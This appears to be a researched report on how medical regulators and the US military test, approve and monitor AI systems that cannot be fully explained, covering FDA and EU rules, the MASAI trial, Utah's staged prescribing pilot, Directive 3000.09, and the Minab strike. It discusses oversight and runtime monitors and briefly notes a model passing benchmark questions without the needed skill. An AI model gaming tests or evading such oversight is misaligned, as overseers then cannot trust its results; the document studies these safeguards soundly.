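### Transparency without explanation

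In the draft, transparency means giving users information about a device's design and performance that they can understand and act on. The label should state that the device uses AI, what its output means, what data the manufacturer used to train and test it, how the device performed in important subgroups, and what its known limitations are. For instance, if the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, a doctor should know that when the device suggests this diagnosis.

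The FDA should receive a description detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent model. A reviewer could use it to spot a risky design or an unsuitable dataset, but not to determine which features the trained network uses, because networks built in exactly the same way can behave differently.

Heat maps and other explanation tools are optional. The draft says they can increase users' confidence in a model's output, but could significantly mislead users if the manufacturer hasn't designed and tested them well. This caution is justified because some heat maps mark a hospital tag whether or not the network uses it. The draft adds that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

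### Changing a device after approval

MedTech Dive reported that most AI devices on the market in January 2025 were "locked", meaning the model did not change after authorisation. A locked model cannot learn new spurious cues, but it also cannot adapt when hospitals buy new scanners. Before 2024, manufacturers generally had to apply again to make a significant change.

A manufacturer can now include a plan for future changes in its original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies to all three routes. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again. FDA Law Blog (2025) lists three parts:

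- a description of each planned change and the performance the new version must reach
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing the change
- an assessment of the change's impact

The FDA recommends planning only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. A manufacturer might plan to retrain a network on images from a new scanner, for example, and commit to releasing the new version only if it detects at least 90% of cancers in images from hospitals that supplied no training data. Some changes still require a new application, and the guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide which ones do (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

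The protocol is the most important part for an opaque network. It should require the external tests, as well as the internal test, to be repeated on every retrained version, because underspecification means that versions with the same internal score can perform differently on outside data.

Monitoring after sale is weaker. The draft guidance says that testing before sale may not completely control the risks, because patients, scanners and users' habits change. It recommends that manufacturers watch for such changes and for falls in performance. But the FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which 96% of AI devices have taken. Manufacturers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a hospital may not recognise a missed tumour as a malfunction, because doctors miss tumours too.

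### What manufacturers have reported

The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 AI devices by September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Eric Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined public summaries of the applications for 130 devices and found that 93 had no publicly reported evaluation at more than one site. For 126 of them, the evidence came only from retrospective studies, which use existing records.

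More recent figures are not much better. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Only 53 summaries (7.7%) reported a prospective study, which follows new patients, and three reported patient outcomes. The summaries for 660 devices (95.5%) gave no demographic information about the people in the data, so doctors could not check whether a device had worked on patients like theirs. A gap in a public summary doesn't prove that the manufacturer skipped the test, because the FDA sees more than the public does.

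Lin and colleagues also found that manufacturers had recalled 40 of the 691 devices (5.8%), 113 times in all, mainly because of software problems. A similar study by Lee and colleagues, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorisation.

These numbers are weak evidence about whether devices rely on spurious cues. A device is recalled only after somebody notices a fault, and a network that follows the wrong cue gives answers that look normal. Researchers had to compare alerts from Epic's sepsis score with hospital records to discover how many patients with sepsis it missed. A low recall rate could therefore mean that devices work well or that nobody has checked them for faults.

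### Testing a model like a trainee doctor

Generative models, such as language models that answer questions about patients, fit these procedures poorly because they accept almost any input and can give different answers to similar questions. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate them. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency considers testing every possible input impractical, so it is exploring an approach based on how doctors qualify.

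The device would first undergo benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge, safety and communication. The manufacturer would then have to confirm that it works in real or realistic conditions. It could do this by running the device on old patient records, by running it in a clinic where clinicians don't act on its answers, or, where the risk warrants it, through a prospective trial. The risk would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The paper does not commit the FDA to anything, and the agency took comments on it until October (FDA, 2026).

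Benchmarks alone would be poor evidence. GPT-5 answered some image questions correctly without the images, which shows that a model can pass part of an exam without the skill the exam should measure. The clinical stage is therefore essential, and regulators will have difficulty deciding which devices need a full trial.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, a medical device needs a CE mark. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a government, reviews the technical documents and clinical evidence for devices in these classes. The manufacturer must keep collecting evidence after sale. The regulation does not require an explanation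 of each output. The skin-cancer network misled by scale bars was on the European market before these rules applied.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that must be assessed by a notified body (an independent certifier). Article 13 requires instructions that let users interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. Information that helps to explain the output is required only "where applicable", so the Act does not ban opaque networks.

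Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop the system. This is stricter than the American guidance, but a doctor with the legal power to override a model may still be unable to tell when it is wrong. A hospital would do better to measure how often its doctors catch mistakes planted in the model's output than to assume that oversight works.

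Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but only for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients. It does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. A hospital could answer both questions without knowing which features determined the network's output.

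The duties for medical devices do not apply yet. Under the Act, they were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed removing medical devices from the direct scope of these duties and regulating their AI through the device rules instead.

The United Kingdom has no general law like the AI Act. Great Britain accepts many devices with a CE mark, so manufacturers can often use their European evidence there too. The British regulator, the MHRA, is working on rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The British approach to explanation does not differ much in substance from the others.

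### What a trial of 106,000 women settles

A randomised trial can provide much stronger evidence than most manufacturers have published. About 106,000 women in Sweden took part in one such trial of AI for breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the final results. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer, sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas.

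| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI did not increase false alarms, and interim results had shown a 44% cut in the work of reading images. Because the women were assigned to groups at random, differences between them are unlikely to explain the result. The trial also tested the software and the radiologists together, so it measured how well the combination works, which is what a screening programme needs to know. Even without an explanation of the network, the trial showed that any spurious cue the software relied on did not do enough harm in these clinics to cancel the benefit.

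The gain in the bottom row comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Some of these may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding them would raise the percentage without helping the women. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better sign of what screening missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI-supported screening is at least about as safe as the usual method and saves work, but weaker evidence that it misses fewer cancers.

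The trial also does not show how the software would perform elsewhere, because it took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine. Results could differ at a clinic that uses different machines or installs a retrained version of the software. An explanation might suggest which differences matter, but the clinic would still have to test them. It could run the software on its own past mammograms before relying on it, then track how many cancers appear between screenings. That count takes time, because the next screening is often two years away.

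### Loosening supervision in Utah

Utah is testing a different way to approve AI by reducing supervision as experience grows. In October 2026 it began a pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review each decision after it is made up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm a mistake can do.

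The formula for tests without failures shows which mistakes this would reveal. The table gives the chance that at least one mistake occurs during each period, assuming mistakes are independent. The chance of catching one is lower if reviewers miss some.

| How often the AI makes the mistake | First 100 patients | First 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
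| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

So the staging should catch common mistakes, such as regularly choosing too strong a treatment. In the first stage, the physician can stop the prescription. In later stages, the patient may already have started treatment by the time a review corrects it. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 will probably not appear before full review ends.

Mistakes confined to a small group are also easy to miss. If 5% of patients belong to a group and the AI prescribes wrongly for one in 20 of them, the first 500 patients include only about 25 people from that group, and there is a 28% chance that none of them receives a wrong prescription. Reviewing extra cases from small groups would help, but somebody would have to know which groups to choose.

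The weekly sample is better at catching sudden changes. Suppose physicians check 50 random cases a week. If a software update makes 10% of prescriptions wrong, the next sample has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one mistake. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, physicians would wait about 20 weeks on average to see a mistake. A new version may also fail in ways the old one did not, which is a good reason to return to full review after a major update.

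Reviewing prescriptions also can't reveal every failure. If a patient leaves out an important fact and the AI doesn't ask about it, the prescription may look reasonable to the physician. A physician who has approved a hundred sensible prescriptions may also read the next ones less carefully. Contacting patients a few weeks later would catch some failures that the records don't show, including treatments that looked right but didn't work.

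## How do armed forces test and approve AI they cannot fully explain?

Armed forces approve opaque AI mainly on test results, as medical regulators do, and then limit where, when and against what it may act. The United States, which has published unusually detailed rules, also wants the relevant personnel to be able to explain the technology in its weapons, but its rules do not define what counts as an explanation. The Pentagon's testers accept that trials of an opaque system reveal little about how it will behave in situations that were not tested.

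### Why weapons are harder to test than X-ray software

An army cannot test a network on data from a war it has not yet fought, whereas a hospital can test one on thousands of old X-rays whose diagnoses doctors already know. The army may have few images of an enemy's newest vehicles, and those images may show the wrong terrain, which matters because radar networks learned to recognise vehicles partly by the ground around them. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses, notes that some systems are also too dangerous to test in live trials and too hard to simulate believably.

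An enemy also changes the conditions on purpose. A tumour does not learn what confuses a scanner, but soldiers can repaint vehicles, set out decoys and jam signals until something works. Porter and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how fast an adversary can find new ways to fool a system and how fast its owner can respond. Suppose the enemy needs e weeks to find each new trick, and the owner needs r weeks to retrain, retest and reissue the software. If the owner notices each trick at once, the share of the time for which the enemy has a working trick is

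r / (e + r)

The share is 20% if the enemy takes eight weeks and the owner two, and 80% if the enemy takes two and the owner eight. Thorough testing makes r longer, so commanders have a reason to cut testing short, even though a hasty fix may add a new fault.

Outside researchers exposed many faulty medical networks because they could use public X-ray collections and copy published designs. They can't do this with secret weapons. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on its review of any particular weapon. Even the military's own testers may lack access. Porter and colleagues report that testers had already been unable to see how several otherwise transparent systems worked because companies claimed the details were proprietary. They also report that the Pentagon's AI centre asked weapons and equipment programmes to declare whether they involved AI. None declared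 that they did, although the centre itself had counted several hundred that did.

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, also requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own rules require a legal review. A lawyer can't judge whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians unless testers can predict how it will behave where the armed forces plan to use it.

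### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it is made available for operations.

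| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | A design that allows appropriate levels of it | A demonstration that the system, training and procedures allow it |
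| Testing | Plans for realistic tests, including enemy action | An assessment based on such tests |
| Later faults | A design that limits failures and their consequences | Proof of quick reprogramming, and monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, to a degree that suits the possible harm. As written, this goes further than American medical guidance, which treats explanation tools as optional. But the directive does not settle how strictly to read the requirement. A strict reading would exclude most neural networks, while a loose one could be satisfied by a developer who explains where the data came from and how training worked, without knowing why the network picks a particular target.

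It also sets no maximum failure rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so officials must decide how many are acceptable. The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is just as open to interpretation. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a commander can meet it by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy the weapon, which may then choose its targets on its own.

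Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior approvals:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or uncrewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, while an operator supervises
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The first exception is broad, because software that finds possible targets, ranks them and suggests when to fire can count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, provided an operator still selects what to attack. The armed services must test such a weapon, but the three officials need not review it. If the operator usually accepts the software's suggestions, the weapon may differ little in practice from an autonomous one.

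The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Congress has since passed a law on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. This rule is sensible for opaque networks because their old test results may not apply after such a change. However, someone has to recognise that the change is substantial, and the scale bars that misled a skin-cancer network would have looked trivial.

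### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has reduced independent oversight of testing while trying to field AI faster. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts at the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the armed services' trials of major weapons. Military Times (2025) reported that the office's staff would fall from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader). Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

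Former officials disagreed about the likely effect of the staff cut. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) reports that some thought the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* describes others' fears of losing independent oversight. The services still run their own tests, so the cut does not leave weapons untested. But Directive 3000.09 relies on the office to oversee standards for realistic trials of autonomous weapons and to set standards for collecting data after fielding. Opaque systems make this work harder, and the office now has half as many staff to do it.

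The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. Nearly two weeks later, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 version as the rule. Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time for analysis and asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops.

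The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Robustness is the hardest of the four to demonstrate for an opaque network. Explainability is not on the list, so the clause about it in Directive 3000.09 may be dropped in the update.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that six had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.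 Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is too few to represent them all. Still, monitoring should be planned from the start, because it is one of the main safeguards when testers can't foresee every failure.

A new Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon wants to begin operating by 1 October 2027, may soon take over part of the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). For now, one task force is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Combining these jobs can speed up learning, because the testers hear directly from the users. It also means that the organisation responsible for getting weapons into use judges whether they are ready, which makes an independent second opinion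 more valuable.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for 2027 would write the directive's review process into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central record of failures and near misses. The draft relies on the operational test office to check that systems work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

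### What the testers say

Porter and colleagues write that testers cannot make inferences about untested scenarios when a system is a black box. Suppose a vehicle detector does well in tests at noon and midnight. Those scores alone give testers no particular reason to test it at dawn. But if they know that it relies on the difference in heat between a vehicle and the ground, they can expect trouble around dawn, when the two may be equally warm.

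For this reason, Porter and colleagues want testers to get a model of what drives a system's decisions, either from its design or from early trials, and then check it. They prefer transparency that developers build in from the start. This preference is sound because a model inferred from trials is a post-hoc explanation, which testers can trust only if it correctly predicts the system's behaviour in new conditions.

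Five years later, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) described much the same problem. It states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because they are opaque, produce unpredictable outputs, are sensitive to small changes in the input, have a huge number of parameters, and depend in complex ways on their training data. Frequent software changes add to the difficulty. These factors make it hard for testers to generalise from particular results to the decision that officials have to make.

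The February guidebook applies this warning only to machine learning. It classes programs that follow rules written by people, however sophisticated, as ordinary software that poses no special difficulty in testing.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) also warns that when a system has black-box components, its performance in untested scenarios is unknown. It adds that when a machine acts without continuous human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user towards the designer, developer and tester. A pilot can compensate for a poor sensor in ways nobody wrote down, but an autonomous aircraft can do so only if its developers prepared it to.

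The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, examined the Air Force's methods in *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* (2023) and recommended that the service appoint a senior official to champion AI testing. Testers have some interest in asking for more testing and better access, but these documents also describe what testing cannot do, which does not obviously serve that interest.

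### Methods for failures nobody foresaw

The September guidebook recommends breaking a mission and the system into parts and testing each one. A drone's attack, for example, might consist of finding, identifying, tracking and striking a vehicle. Testers can then concentrate on the opaque parts and check the rest like ordinary software. If each of the four steps succeeds 99% of the time and they fail independently, the mission succeeds about 96% of the time.

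In practice the parts may not fail independently, because smoke can disturb several of them at once. Failures can also come from how the parts interact, as in the Uber crash, where the danger came largely from how other software handled the classifier's changing answers. Testing in parts makes it easier to locate a known fault, but the developer still has to test the whole system to find faults that arise between parts.

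Repeated testing, from the first prototype to the finished weapon, catches mistakes earlier and shows whether a fix has caused new ones. It gives less assurance about rare failures than the total number of trials suggests. Suppose a developer issues a new version every month for a year, and each passes 1,000 trials without a failure. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3% for each version. To pool all 12,000 trials and claim a bound of 0.025%, the developer would have to show that the updates did not affect the relevant failures, which is hard with an opaque network.

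Testers can learn more from the same number of trials by searching for weak points. The September guidebook includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail, and automated searches for outliers and for the boundaries of good performance. These methods can reveal failures that random trials would probably miss, but they do not produce a failure rate, because testers chose the cases for their difficulty. Even if a search finds no weaknesses, an enemy may find some by searching better.

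Separate software that enforces limits on a running weapon can reduce the harm from a failure whose cause nobody foresaw, as monitors can in aircraft. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to finish its attack within the intended time and area or, if it cannot, to stop or ask an operator. A simple program can check the clock and the position, but it cannot identify a vehicle inside the permitted area as an ambulance. It also depends on its own sensors, so an enemy who falsifies the satellite navigation signal may be able to shift the area it enforces.

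Porter and colleagues recommend a further method for the hardest cases, which they compare to training junior doctors. The armed forces would first let the system use only its least risky abilities, under supervision, while it recorded what it would have done with the riskier ones. For example, a drone allowed only to navigate and film could log which vehicles it would have attacked, and analysts could check those choices later. Testers would gain realistic data without risking a mistaken attack. But someone would still have to find out what each vehicle was, and the enemy would not react as it would to real attacks.

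Monitoring an AI system after it is fielded can reveal failures that every earlier method missed, but only after they happen, and only if someone finds out whether the system was right. A hospital can usually find out later whether a patient had cancer, but after a strike in enemy territory, the attacking side may be unable to visit the site. Porter and colleagues propose building recorders into AI systems so that testers can use data from exercises and real missions. The recorders would show what a system detected and decided, but not whether it was right.

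The Pentagon's ability to learn about mistaken strikes has also weakened. According to Military Times, an inspector general's review released in May 2026 found that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told a congressional hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongly targeting civilians. Without that information, monitoring can't serve its purpose for the most serious failures.

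### Is testing enough?

Arthur Holland Michel's 2020 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), *The Black Box, Unlocked*, distinguishes predictability, which is how well people can anticipate what a system will do, from understandability, which is how well they can make sense of why it does it. A system can have one without the other, so an explanation would not by itself make a weapon safe. The study also distinguishes how consistently the technology performs from how predictable an operation is, since even a reliable weapon can have surprising effects in a complicated place.

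The International Committee of the Red Cross took a firmer position in May 2021, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would restrict other autonomous weapons, for example by type of target, area and length of use. The proposal concerns a weapon's effects, so it need not ban every weapon that uses a neural network. A network that nobody can explain might have predictable effects when it defends a ship against incoming missiles far from civilians, but not when it is used in a city. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the American directive inadequate to address the ethical, legal and security risks.

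NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. Commanders have a strong reason to avoid weapons that miss the enemy or hit their own troops, but a weaker reason to avoid harm they may never hear about, such as a mistaken attack on civilians in territory they do not control. Horowitz also thinks it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

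Delay also carries risks. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine. Its account of those systems is not entirely consistent, since it also states that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy in drones, but the general point is sound. If a base has no working defence against drones, waiting another year for better tests may lead to more deaths than using an imperfect defence would.

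In September 2026 Hegseth applied this reasoning to counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains that commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. Approvers are to grant interim or conditional permission when tests point to a low or manageable risk, and to reuse earlier approvals for the same threat. Lawyers should finish reviewing these weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Reusing test results saves time and is reasonable for a jammer that behaves the same way everywhere. Before reusing them for a neural network, approvers should check whether the new site differs in ways the earlier tests did not cover.

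The harm from delay can justify accepting more risk, but it does not make a weapon's behaviour more certain. The CSIS paper also calls for experiments in controlled settings and for "mature evaluation" of where systems fail. Its proposal is therefore closer to staged fielding than to skipping tests.

Requiring a human to approve each attack is another safeguard, but its value depends on how much time and information that person has. Anna Mysyshyn, an AI-governance researcher, told the same hearing as Klasing that "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". An operator may see a recommendation without enough evidence to challenge it, much as clinicians followed biased models in Jabbour's trial. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers to ask not only how autonomous a system is but also whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails,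 and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

### The dispute over Anthropic's models

Doubts about AI's reliability led to an open conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon later asked the companies to allow all lawful uses of their models. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough to power them.

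On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A district court blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court undid the block in April. By 1 October an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

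The Pentagon's answer mostly concerns who should decide. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon has moved to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The June memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on. A defence official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for lawful use. The official added that Directive 3000.09 keeps a human in the loop, but the Congressional Research Service reads the directive as not requiring one.

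The military has a legitimate interest in not losing a tool in the middle of an operation, but that doesn't make Amodei wrong about reliability. Even if he is right, who should have the final say remains a separate question. Tests of a particular model in a particular weapon could help settle whether he is right. As of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon, so outsiders had no such results to examine.

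### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, Palantir's Maven system, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the school strike. The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November.

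This public record does not show that an opaque network caused the deaths. NOTUS reports that the military had labelled the school as a military facility, apparently because its data were out of date. If so, even a fully readable system might have recommended the building as a target, since it would have started from a false record. An explanation would have helped only if it had shown the age and source of the record to someone with the time and authority to stop the strike.

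Opacity could still have contributed. The software might have hidden the age of the data, ranked the target too highly, or made a weak recommendation look certain. People might also have checked less carefully because they trusted it. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this is not a measure of how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams may have worked at once and chosen some targets long before.

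The case does show why rules for autonomous weapons may miss important uses of AI. If a person selected the school from a list that software had helped to prepare, the senior review in Directive 3000.09 would not normally apply. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence act would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. To establish what went wrong in Minab, investigators would need the record that identified the building, the date of that record, the software's output, the warnings, and the times when people reviewed and approved the strike.
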